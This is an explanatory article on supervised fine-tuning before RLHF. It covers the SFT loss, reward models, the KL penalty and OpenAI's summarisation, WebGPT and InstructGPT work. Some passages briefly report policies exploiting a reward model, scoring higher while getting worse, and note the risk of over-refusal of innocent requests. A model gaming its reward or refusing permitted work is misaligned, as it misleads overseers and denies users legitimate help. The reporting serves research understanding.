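# Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples before reinforcement learning from human feedback

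## How a language model is trained on examples and ratings

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on chosen answers to given prompts. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into one that answers questions and carries out instructions. OpenAI made the stage widely known with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. In the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model first learned through SFT to imitate example answers written by people. It then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its own answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), modern models that go through RLHF always go through SFT first.

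A language model can also write the example answers. The developer can then pay people to rate them and train on the ones with the highest ratings. The training calculation is the same as for answers written by people.

### What a base model does

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers until real text from the internet gets a high probability.

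This procedure doesn't ensure that a model will continue a request by answering it. Ouyang and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt in French that asked for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. This is a sensible continuation of a web page, since a page with one writing exercise often has several. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine. The researchers chose the prompt to show this contrast, but they did not select among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 can do such tasks if the user words the prompt more carefully.

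In another of their examples, the prompt contained a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam paper, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time. The base model could therefore already produce an answer, but it was not likely enough to do so.

SFT changes these likelihoods. Researchers describe this as changing the model's *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, $x$, and the action is a complete answer, $y$, so the policy is the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each answer given the prompt. A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes to show the model how to answer a prompt.

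### The SFT loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstration has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a special token that marks the end of the answer. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum looks like this:

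| Token | Probability before SFT | Loss | Probability after SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end of answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| whole answer | 0.01 | about 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The last row follows from the others because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The probabilities multiply to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the negative logarithm of 0.01 is about 4.6. In practice, developers average the loss over many examples and adjust the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it. In this example, the largest improvement comes from the end token. A base model tends to keep generating text after the answer, and SFT trains it to stop.

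The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but the data and the tokens that count toward the loss are different. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' questions. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this masking as starting the sum in the loss at the first token of the answer.

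*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) expresses the loss equivalently as the mismatch between the model's probabilities and a target distribution at each position. The target is strict, with probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other token. In the example, the target for "Lyon" as a first token is 0, and so is the target for "The", although "The capital of France is Paris" would have been a good answer.

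### Why this is imitation

SFT is a form of imitation learning, a family of methods that researchers developed for robots and self-driving cars. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines imitation learning as approaching an expert's performance using only records of the expert's behaviour, without observing a reward. The simplest such method is behaviour cloning, which treats each of the expert's actions as the right label for the situation in which the expert took it. SFT is behaviour cloning where the situation is the prompt and the answer so far, and the action is the next token. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) proves that the two are the same up to a constant, given a suitable choice of loss for each step, and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on answering questions with the help of a web browser, uses the terms as synonyms.

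The model therefore learns from answers that it did not produce, and no part of the loss measures how serious an error is. In the example, the loss on the first token is 1.61 however the untrained model distributes the 80 per cent of probability that it did not give to "Paris". All of it could be on "The", which would probably begin a correct answer, or on "Lyon", which would begin a false one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticises maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, for treating an invented fact in a summary the same as an unusual choice of synonym. It also objects that maximum likelihood pushes a model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

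The logarithm in the standard loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Such a token may be a fact the model needs to learn, or it may be a labeller's odd phrasing. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the standard loss with alternatives such as $-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a token at 1 per cent, the push from $-p$ is a hundredth of the push from $-\log p$. Across 27 benchmarks in seven domains, the alternatives did better where the model was already strong at the task, the logarithm did better where it was weak, and neither was consistently better in between. The standard loss is therefore a sensible default, particularly for material new to the model.

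Imitation also probably limits how good a model's answers can get. A model that perfectly imitated a group of writers would, on average, produce answers no better than theirs, and judges would prefer its answers about half the time. Nakano and colleagues allow that a model could do slightly better than the writers by averaging out their occasional mistakes.

A further worry is that mistakes can compound in long answers. During training, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning taken from a demonstration, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this problem. An imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visited can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps,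 because one mistake can lead it into situations the expert never showed. For a 200-token answer with an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, the worst case is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.02 if errors did not compound.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and it is flexible enough to represent the expert. In their simplified text-generation experiments, sequence length mostly made little difference. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the mismatch drives models into regions without training data, where they inevitably hallucinate. However, people who write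 demonstrations do vary in their choices, and for such experts the same proofs leave quadratic growth possible unless, roughly speaking, mistakes are recoverable.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, recording the situations it gets into, and asking the expert what to do in them. For a language model, this would mean paying people to take over half-finished answers that had already gone wrong. It is usually easier to have people rate the model's answers.

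### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

Labellers are people hired to write demonstrations and judge model outputs. A *rating* is a score for one output on its own. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected both in one sitting. Labellers first rated each output separately from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs to that prompt, with ties allowed. A ranking of four outputs without ties contains six comparisons.

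A demonstration carries the most information because it specifies every token, but the labeller has to be able to write a good answer. A labeller who judges answers only has to recognise a good one. A rating also gives an absolute level of quality, so a developer can use it to throw out bad outputs. A comparison does not, because a labeller can still prefer one of two bad answers. However, comparisons don't require labellers to share a scale. One labeller's 5 may be another's 6, and if nearly every output earns a 6, the ratings no longer distinguish good outputs from better ones. Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over scores for their training data, citing earlier research in support.

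Whether a judgement is a rating or a comparison also determines where it can be used in training. With ratings, a developer can keep the outputs rated at or above a threshold and use them in the SFT loss exactly as if a person had written them. OpenAI did this for deployed models with samples rated 7 out of 7. An output rated just below the threshold then has no effect on this training. A comparison cannot be used in the SFT loss in this way, because that loss has no term for the rejected answer.

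### The three steps

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on labellers' demonstrations with the SFT loss. Next, labellers ranked several outputs, mostly from supervised models, for the same prompt. OpenAI used the resulting comparisons to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number that estimates how good an answer is. Finally, OpenAI used the supervised model as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The policy wrote answers to new prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then made answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the policy could change in one update.

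The reward model learns from differences in score. If $r(x, y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the first answer. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73 per cent, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Since the level of the scores is arbitrary, OpenAI shifted them so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

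A developer can train a separate reward model on the comparisons or fit the policy to them directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that using a separate reward model often gives better results in practice, even though the extra step loses information.

One danger is that the policy finds answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets the strength. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

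$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the supervised model gives each a probability of 0.5. If reinforcement learning moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed, and about 0.69 if the policy gave B a probability of 0. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

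The divergence is not symmetric, and SFT uses it in the opposite direction from reinforcement learning. Minimizing the SFT loss minimizes the divergence from the demonstrations' distribution to the model's. If labellers wrote A half the time and B half the time, a model that gave B no probability would have an infinite loss, however poor an answer B was. In the reinforcement learning stage, dropping B adds a penalty of 0.69$\beta$, which the gain in reward outweighs if the reward model scores B far enough below A.

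## 2019 to 2021: imitation as the first step in learning from human feedback

Over four projects between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI came to use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The main summarising models in the first project did not train on demonstrations, but the model in the last project needed them even to attempt its task.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

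Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a book excerpt either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices was then used to fine-tune the language model with PPO.

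Only the style tasks always had a supervised stage, and it used ordinary text rather than demonstrations. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Labellers then judged only style. To keep the text coherent and on topic, the researchers relied on the KL penalty, which held the policy close to the book-trained model. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the model before reinforcement learning 88 per cent of the time for happy continuations and 86 per cent for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference.

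For summaries, the main models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, with up to 60,000 human labels. Both datasets included reference summaries written by people, but these models ignored them. The researchers also trained one model on the reference summaries with SFT alone, and another with SFT followed by reinforcement learning (RL). They could therefore test whether it helps to imitate first:

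| Measure | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' preference, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Labellers' preference, news | 74% | 26% |
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labellers clearly preferred the models trained without imitation, but those models mostly copied sentences from the text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The models trained on reference summaries paraphrased instead, often badly, for example by swapping names.

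However, accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones, 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. They liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were just checking for copying because it was quick, and concluded that the labels did not measure the quality they wanted to measure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against starting with imitation.

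An earlier version of the project had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers abandoned ratings after running into two common problems: labellers used the scale differently, and their scores bunched together. Bunching also made careless workers hard to detect, since they could guess a common score, and labellers' standards drifted as the policy changed. These problems may have come more from how the labellers were managed than from ratings themselves. Two years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) described working closely with a trained group of labellers and reported that a reward model trained to predict ratings was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons.

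### Filtered Reddit summaries and the supervised model

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with larger models, and this time they started every policy with SFT. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control, and they gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

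The demonstrations were free to collect, because people who post on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), but their quality varied widely. The researchers started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, follow-up posts with titles such as "Update", posts on certain topics such as suicide, and anything longer than 512 tokens. They used the remaining 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, because it does not need reference summaries.

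For SFT they also filtered the summaries, dropping those with too much profanity, those that began with "Edit" or "P.S.", and those outside a range of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts. The length limits were mainly meant to make comparisons between models fair, but the researchers had also noticed that very short summaries were usually poor. Consistent with this, their reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of a kept summary.

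The model fine-tuned on these summaries served several purposes:

- It was the starting policy for reinforcement learning and the reference for the KL penalty.
- It was the starting point for the reward model.
- It wrote the initial summaries for labellers to compare.
- It was the baseline that the final policy had to beat.

It also helped the researchers monitor the labellers. Most batches included some pairs of a supervised model's summary and a reference summary. A change in how often labellers chose one kind over the other would have suggested that their standards were shifting.

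Stiennon and colleagues found a practical reason to keep the policy near the supervised model. They trained several policies against an early reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. As the policies moved further away, their summaries first improved and then got worse, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

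Wu and colleagues ran into a related problem when they considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy. Reinforcement learning had made the outputs less varied, and at one point the policy strongly favoured summaries that began "[X] reflects". They therefore started every round from the latest supervised model and also used it as the reference for the penalty.

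### Why imitation fell behind

To evaluate the Reddit models, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between each model's summary and the one by the post's author. Labellers preferred the model's summary in 61 per cent of comparisons for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, and in 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage over the supervised models, about a third of it at 6.7 billion parameters. With length controlled for, labellers still preferred the feedback model of that size to the Reddit authors about 65 per cent of the time.

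A model that imitates the Reddit authors and makes some mistakes of its own would be expected to score somewhat below 50 per cent. The ratings fit this explanation. Labellers gave 7 out of 7 for overall quality to 23 per cent of the reference summaries and 20 per cent of the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries, but to 45 per cent of those by the feedback model of the same size. The SFT loss counts poor demonstrations like any others, so a larger model can get better at predicting them. The researchers reduced this problem by having every model choose its most probable next token instead of drawing at random, but this can't remove faults that are common in the references.

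The result did not show whether the problem was imitation itself or the quality of the Reddit summaries being imitated. For a fair test, labellers would have had to spend as much time writing good summaries as they had spent comparing summaries, which was thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive.

Wu and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind. They trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books by summarising passages of about 600 tokens, then summarising the summaries, and so on up to the full book. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. On passages from the beginnings of books, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

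Comparisons also took less time. Including reading, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8. At those rates, the 10,000 demonstrations would take about 1,080 hours and the equally good mixture about 690. Wu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on comparisons is more efficient once a policy has reached a certain quality. This is better evidence than the Reddit result because the demonstrations were good, although it comes from a single task and model size.

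The book project also produced an example of errors building up in a long answer. In a randomly chosen summary of the novel *Dear Edward*, the largest supervised model repeated one sentence, about a boy who was famous for surviving a plane crash, until the end. The summary got an overall rating of 1 out of 7. A summary by a model trained with reinforcement learning got a 6, but the researchers had picked the book from among those with a reinforcement learning summary rated 6.

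### Demonstrations for a task the base model cannot attempt

A base model can produce some sort of summary if the prompt ends with "TL;DR". In WebGPT, however, Nakano and colleagues used a text-only web browser with its own commands for searching, following links and quoting passages. GPT-3 had not learned the format of these commands, so the researchers paid people to answer questions with the same browser and recorded what they did. They collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons between model answers, which took about 10 minutes each. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

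SFT, or behaviour cloning, on the demonstrations produced a model that could use the browser. WebGPT then tested two ways of improving the 175-billion-parameter version with a reward model, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* answers from the cloned model and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training.

Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68 per cent of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to the cloned model's 58 per cent of the time, and combining the two methods improved little on selection alone. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, which would be surprising for imitation alone.

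Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection worked better. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the results afterwards. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so drawing many of them helps less. However, selection takes more computation because the model has to attempt every question 64 times.

The improvement over imitation therefore depended more on human comparisons than on reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) provides further evidence. Its method trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning, and in the paper's experiments it matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at summarising and at answering single messages.

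Collecting more demonstrations would have been a slow way to get the same improvement. In WebGPT, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the average reward score by about 0.13, which means labellers would prefer the better model's answer about 53 per cent of the time. If that trend continued, matching best-of-64 selection would take almost six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

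Nakano and colleagues also found that imitation was easy to underestimate. Much of the original gap between cloning and reinforcement learning disappeared when they tuned how randomly the cloned model chose tokens and how many times it trained on the demonstrations.

Training usually stops when the validation loss, measured on held-out demonstrations, stops falling. After that point the model is overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. In WebGPT, however, the reward model's scores for the answers usually kept improving beyond that point, so the researchers used these scores to decide when to stop. They trained the largest model for three passes through the data.

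A likely explanation is that the validation loss depends on the probability of the demonstrator's exact words, while the reward model scores the answer the model writes. If a model becomes too confident in its own wording, its loss can rise sharply even though its answers are no worse. Stiennon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had trained their supervised models for only one pass over the data, so their comparisons may have made imitation look a little weaker than it was.

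### The view at the end of 2021

By the end of 2021, these researchers treated imitation as a way to bring a model to a reasonable standard before comparisons could improve it further. Nakano and colleagues collected comparisons because they doubted that demonstrations alone would take a model far beyond human performance. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to be especially useful for tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. Imitation was also useful on its own. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of examples written to reflect chosen values.

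All four projects trained models for narrow tasks, where researchers could describe a good answer in a page or two of instructions. It was not yet clear how many demonstrations a model would need to handle whatever users might ask.

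## Early 2022: the demonstrations behind InstructGPT

OpenAI trained the supervised version of InstructGPT on 12,725 prompts, each with an answer written by a labeller. Stiennon and colleagues had used about ten times as many Reddit summaries for a single task, while the new demonstrations had to cover tasks ranging from sorting tweets to writing stories.

### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on the requests its customers would make, but few of their early prompts were suitable. Customers used GPT-3 through an API, which lets other software send text to the model, and wrote their prompts as text for it to continue. In an illustrative example from Ouyang and colleagues, a customer looking for a boy's name starts a numbered list with "Alfred" and "Theo" and leaves the third line blank.

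The researchers therefore asked labellers to write the first prompts themselves. There were three kinds:

- For plain prompts, labellers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied.
- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several queries with answers. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the answers.
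- For user-based prompts, they wrote requests to fit the uses that people had described when applying for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate labeller first turned the applications into vague tasks without identifying details.

OpenAI used these data to train a first model with SFT and released it to customers in January 2021. Because the model responded to instructions, customers began writing instructions that OpenAI could collect. OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, not from customers' finished products. A notice on the Playground could tell people that OpenAI might train on what they typed.

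The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than about 200 from each organisation and filtered personal information out of the training data. They put all of an organisation's prompts into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a model could not do well in the tests just because it had trained on other prompts from the same organisation.

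Customers' prompts dominated the later stages of training, but not SFT:

| Training prompts for | Written by labellers | From customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Ouyang and colleagues write in the conference version of their paper that most of the prompts came from customers and a small number from labellers. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), mentions only customers' prompts when it describes the demonstrations. This is misleading for the SFT data, because labellers wrote 89 per cent of its prompts.

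The figure of 11,295 also overstates how many different tasks the labellers thought of. If a labeller wrote an instruction with $K$ query-answer pairs, the researchers could make $K$ training examples from it. Each example had a different query to answer, preceded by the other $K-1$ pairs as worked examples. Five labelled tweets would give five training examples, each with four labelled tweets followed by a fifth for the model to label.

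### Long prompts and short answers

The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens (about a sentence) for prompts written by labellers and 39 for prompts from customers. The labellers' prompts were much longer than the customers', with a median of 324 tokens compared with 67. The few-shot format probably explains much of this, since a prompt with worked examples is long and the answer to a classification task may be one word.

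The training answers averaged 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, with a few long answers raising both averages. They came to roughly 550,000 tokens in total. Answers to customers' prompts made up about 23 per cent of these tokens, twice customers' share of the prompts. If OpenAI masked the prompts, as developers normally do, the model learned to predict only the answers.

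The supervised model trained on prompts unlike those it would later receive. The median training prompt had 283 tokens, while the median prompt in the final test set, which came from customers, had 49.

### Choosing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Earlier projects had mostly needed people who could judge a summary. These labellers would see a much wider range of requests, some of them on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to choose them:

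1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning that they could cause strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own marks.
2. Candidates ranked several model outputs by overall quality. Again the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements.
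3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that required some care. The researchers rated these answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The fourth criterion had no cutoff. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants about their knowledge instead. The cutoffs for the other criteria were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

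The first two criteria favoured candidates who agreed with OpenAI's researchers, so a candidate with consistent but different ideas about what makes a good answer would have been less likely to get the job. This makes sense for a company that wants labellers to apply its instructions, but it also means the data reflects the researchers' preferences more than you would expect from the number of labellers.

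The researchers trained the labellers they hired, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to stay in close contact. Labellers agreed with each other on 73 per cent of comparisons. To check the results, the researchers hired a second group from the same two companies without giving them the screening test, and these labellers agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. The screening therefore did not obviously make judgements more consistent, although the two groups may have judged different outputs.

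### Helpfulness first

Labellers tried to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. When a helpful answer might be false or harmful, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data. It reversed this instruction for the final evaluations, where labellers generally put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

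OpenAI thus trained and evaluated its models by different standards. Ouyang and colleagues state that the evaluation standard is the one they really care about, but training for it would have meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left for later work. They thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust what the model refuses, because different products carry different risks. They also thought a model might generalise too far from examples of refusal and turn down innocent requests, a problem now called over-refusal.

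The SFT data contained few cases where this choice mattered. Labellers marked 0.9 per cent of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9 per cent of the reward model's. If those rates hold for the full datasets, about 115 SFT prompts and 2,300 reward model prompts were sensitive. These numbers are approximate because OpenAI changed the categories during the project and labellers did not check every prompt for every category. Requests for a moral judgement were also rarer in the SFT data, at 0.3 per cent compared with 1.1 per cent.

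The difference probably arose because labellers wrote most of the SFT prompts, and people who invent tasks for an employer are likely to avoid offensive ones. Customers had no such reason to hold back. OpenAI had tested candidates on writing careful answers to sensitive prompts, but those it hired rarely needed this skill when writing demonstrations.

### Whose preferences the data contain

Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey, which gives some idea of who wrote the demonstrations. Twenty-two per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most thought the pay was fair.

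Ouyang and colleagues list themselves as an influence alongside the labellers, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. They also list OpenAI's customers, who supplied prompts. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. Customers had less direct influence on the SFT data than on the later stages.

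According to OpenAI, the models were biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people because they were trained on English instructions. About 96 per cent of the data was in English, so some such bias is likely. It is harder to say which English speakers' values these were, because the survey showed that many of the people writing the answers were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. They were also trying to meet the standards of researchers at an American company.

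Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 per cent. The small drop suggests that the labellers shared a standard and that the data did not just reflect the tastes of a few individuals.

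However, all five groups had passed the same screening for agreement with the researchers, so the test can't show how well the data would represent a wider public. The test also used comparisons, not demonstrations, and labellers may differ more in how they write than in which of two answers they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues claim that the method can fit a model to a particular group of people, not that labellers, customers or researchers are the right source of preferences.

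### Sixteen passes over the same answers

OpenAI trained each supervised model for 16 epochs, or 16 passes through the full set of demonstrations. The learning rate (which controls how far each update changes the parameters) and the batch size (the number of examples per update) depended on the size of the model.

| Model size | Learning rate at the start | Batch size | Updates in 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
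| 1.3 and 6 billion parameters | 0.00000965 | 32 | about 6,400 |
| 175 billion parameters | 0.00000503 | 8 | about 25,500 |

The learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. The researchers also used dropout of 0.2, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain signals inside the network during training to make memorising examples harder. They tried seven learning rates for each of the smaller models and five for the largest, and also searched over the number of epochs.

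Ouyang and colleagues chose the final supervised models using the reward model's scores for their answers to validation prompts, because they had found that these scores predicted labellers' preferences better than the validation loss did. The reward model had learned from comparisons, so even the model trained only on demonstrations depended partly on them. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a separate supervised model trained for only two epochs.

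The validation loss was lowest after one epoch and then rose, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. WebGPT had shown a milder version of the same effect over three epochs.

Suppose a prompt has two equally good first words, A and B, and one bad first word, C. Labellers who write demonstrations start with A half the time and B the other half.

| Training | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average validation loss |
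|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a few updates | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After many epochs | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

The loss almost doubles because half of the held-out demonstrations begin with B, and the model now gives B a probability of only 5 per cent. But a labeller now sees the bad word in one answer in 100 instead of one in ten. Nearly all the answers begin with A, but this does not lower the ratings because the labeller sees only one answer at a time.

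More recent experiments have found the same pattern in other settings. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes models overfitted to a very small set of texts. People rated the models' open-ended writing more highly after the overfitting, and the models rarely repeated long passages from the training data. When the overfitted models always chose the most probable token, their text was less repetitive than text sampled from the original models.

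In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions while keeping the number of updates fixed. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 17 per cent of difficult maths and science questions correctly after one epoch on 51,200 solutions, and 39 per cent after 32 epochs on 1,600. With more epochs, validation loss rose and the model became more confident in its predictions.

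Part of that improvement came from the model learning, through repetition, to finish its answers before reaching the length limit. It finished only 24 per cent of them after one epoch and about 89 per cent after 32. This probably mattered less for InstructGPT, whose demonstrations were mostly a sentence or two. Kopiczko and colleagues treat the full explanation as an open problem. They also found that improvement ended once a model could predict almost every token in its training data. The accuracy of their smallest model fell from 29 per cent at 8 epochs to 12 per cent at 128.

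In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on business tasks, with 5,000 examples of each task. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and had risen by 40 to 120 per cent at eight epochs on the harder tasks. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the answers as good as before or better, so task ratings alone would not have revealed the rise in loss.

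Over the same period, some models got worse at following other instructions. One model trained on customer support met all the requirements in 73 per cent of the prompts in a general test after two epochs, but only 34 per cent after eight. InstructGPT's data covered many kinds of task, which probably reduced this danger, but the danger was still a reason to check more than one measure. The trained models also had an unusual advantage in this experiment, because O'Neill and colleagues had revised the training examples until they passed the same judge's criteria.

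Validation loss is misleading mainly as a guide to when to stop training. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, keeping the model, the task and the number of epochs the same, a lower loss generally went with better answers.

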